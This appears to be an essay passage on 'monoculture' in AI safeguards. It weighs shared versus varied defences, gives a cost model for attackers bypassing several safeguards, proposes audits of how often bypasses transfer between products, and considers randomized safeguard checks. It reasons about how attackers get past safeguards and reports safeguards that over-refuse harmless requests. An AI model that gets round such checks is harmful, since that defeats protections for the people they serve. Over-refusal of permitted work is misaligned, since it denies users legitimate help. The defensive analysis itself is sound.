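Research on monoculture in AI also raises a concern about honest users. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the subject to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. They showed that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each organization and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would. Later researchers measured how often systems with shared components reject the same people. Similarly, if every AI service used the same safeguards, a person whose harmless requests set off false alarms could have no other service to turn to.

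Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the worry about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere. They also point out that everyone could use a single ensemble of all the different algorithms, which would still be a monoculture but could perform at least as well as the original mixture, and often better.

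The threshold model can extend Hedden and Raghavan's argument to adversaries, which the argument itself doesn't cover. Suppose five safeguards each cost $900 to bypass, and bypassing one doesn't help with the others. In a mixed market where each safeguard protects a fifth of the targets, an attacker can reach one fifth for $900. If every target layers all five, the attacker must spend $4,500 but then reaches all of them. Both arrangements have the same adaptation threshold, 50% in the earlier example. The layered ensemble is safer against attackers who can't afford all five bypasses, but an attacker who buys all five reaches every protected target under either arrangement. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results also suggest that the ensemble would refuse a great many harmless requests.

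### Middle courses

Regulators could set a common minimum and let each company decide how to meet it. FAR.AI's proposed standard is already close to this, since it specifies the attacks a model must withstand but not the defences. This approach suits provider-side safeguards particularly well because adversaries go to the capable service with the weakest safeguards, so raising the minimum does more good than making the strong services differ from each other. The different implementations also give some protection if one kind of defence fails.

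Using different safeguards adds little protection if companies start from the same base model or train on the same answers. An auditor could check for this by testing whether bypasses that work on one product also work on the others. If the auditor published the transfer rates but not the bypasses, buyers could see how much the safeguards really differ. Auditors could also count how many attacks it takes to break every product, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did, and see whether the number falls from year to year.

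Alternatively, everyone could run the same product with different settings. Varying only the strictness would achieve little, because a bypass that works against the strictest setting will usually work against the others too. For example, the Kelihos malware eventually delivered its messages even with a six-hour greylisting delay. Deployments that differ in which layers they run, or in what order, should do better. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the same seven components in a different order are a different system.

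However, each version would need its own testing. One of their probes, set to block 1% of ordinary instructions, blocked 26% of the harmless requests in their main benchmark. A small organization may not have the staff to find and correct errors like that, so a vendor could offer a few combinations it has already tested.

A service could also pick at random which safeguard checks each request. With five safeguards, a bypass that works against only one of them would succeed a fifth of the time. An attacker who loses nothing when a request fails would keep trying and need five attempts on average. Random checks therefore help mainly where the attacker loses something when an attempt is blocked, such as an account that is hard to replace.
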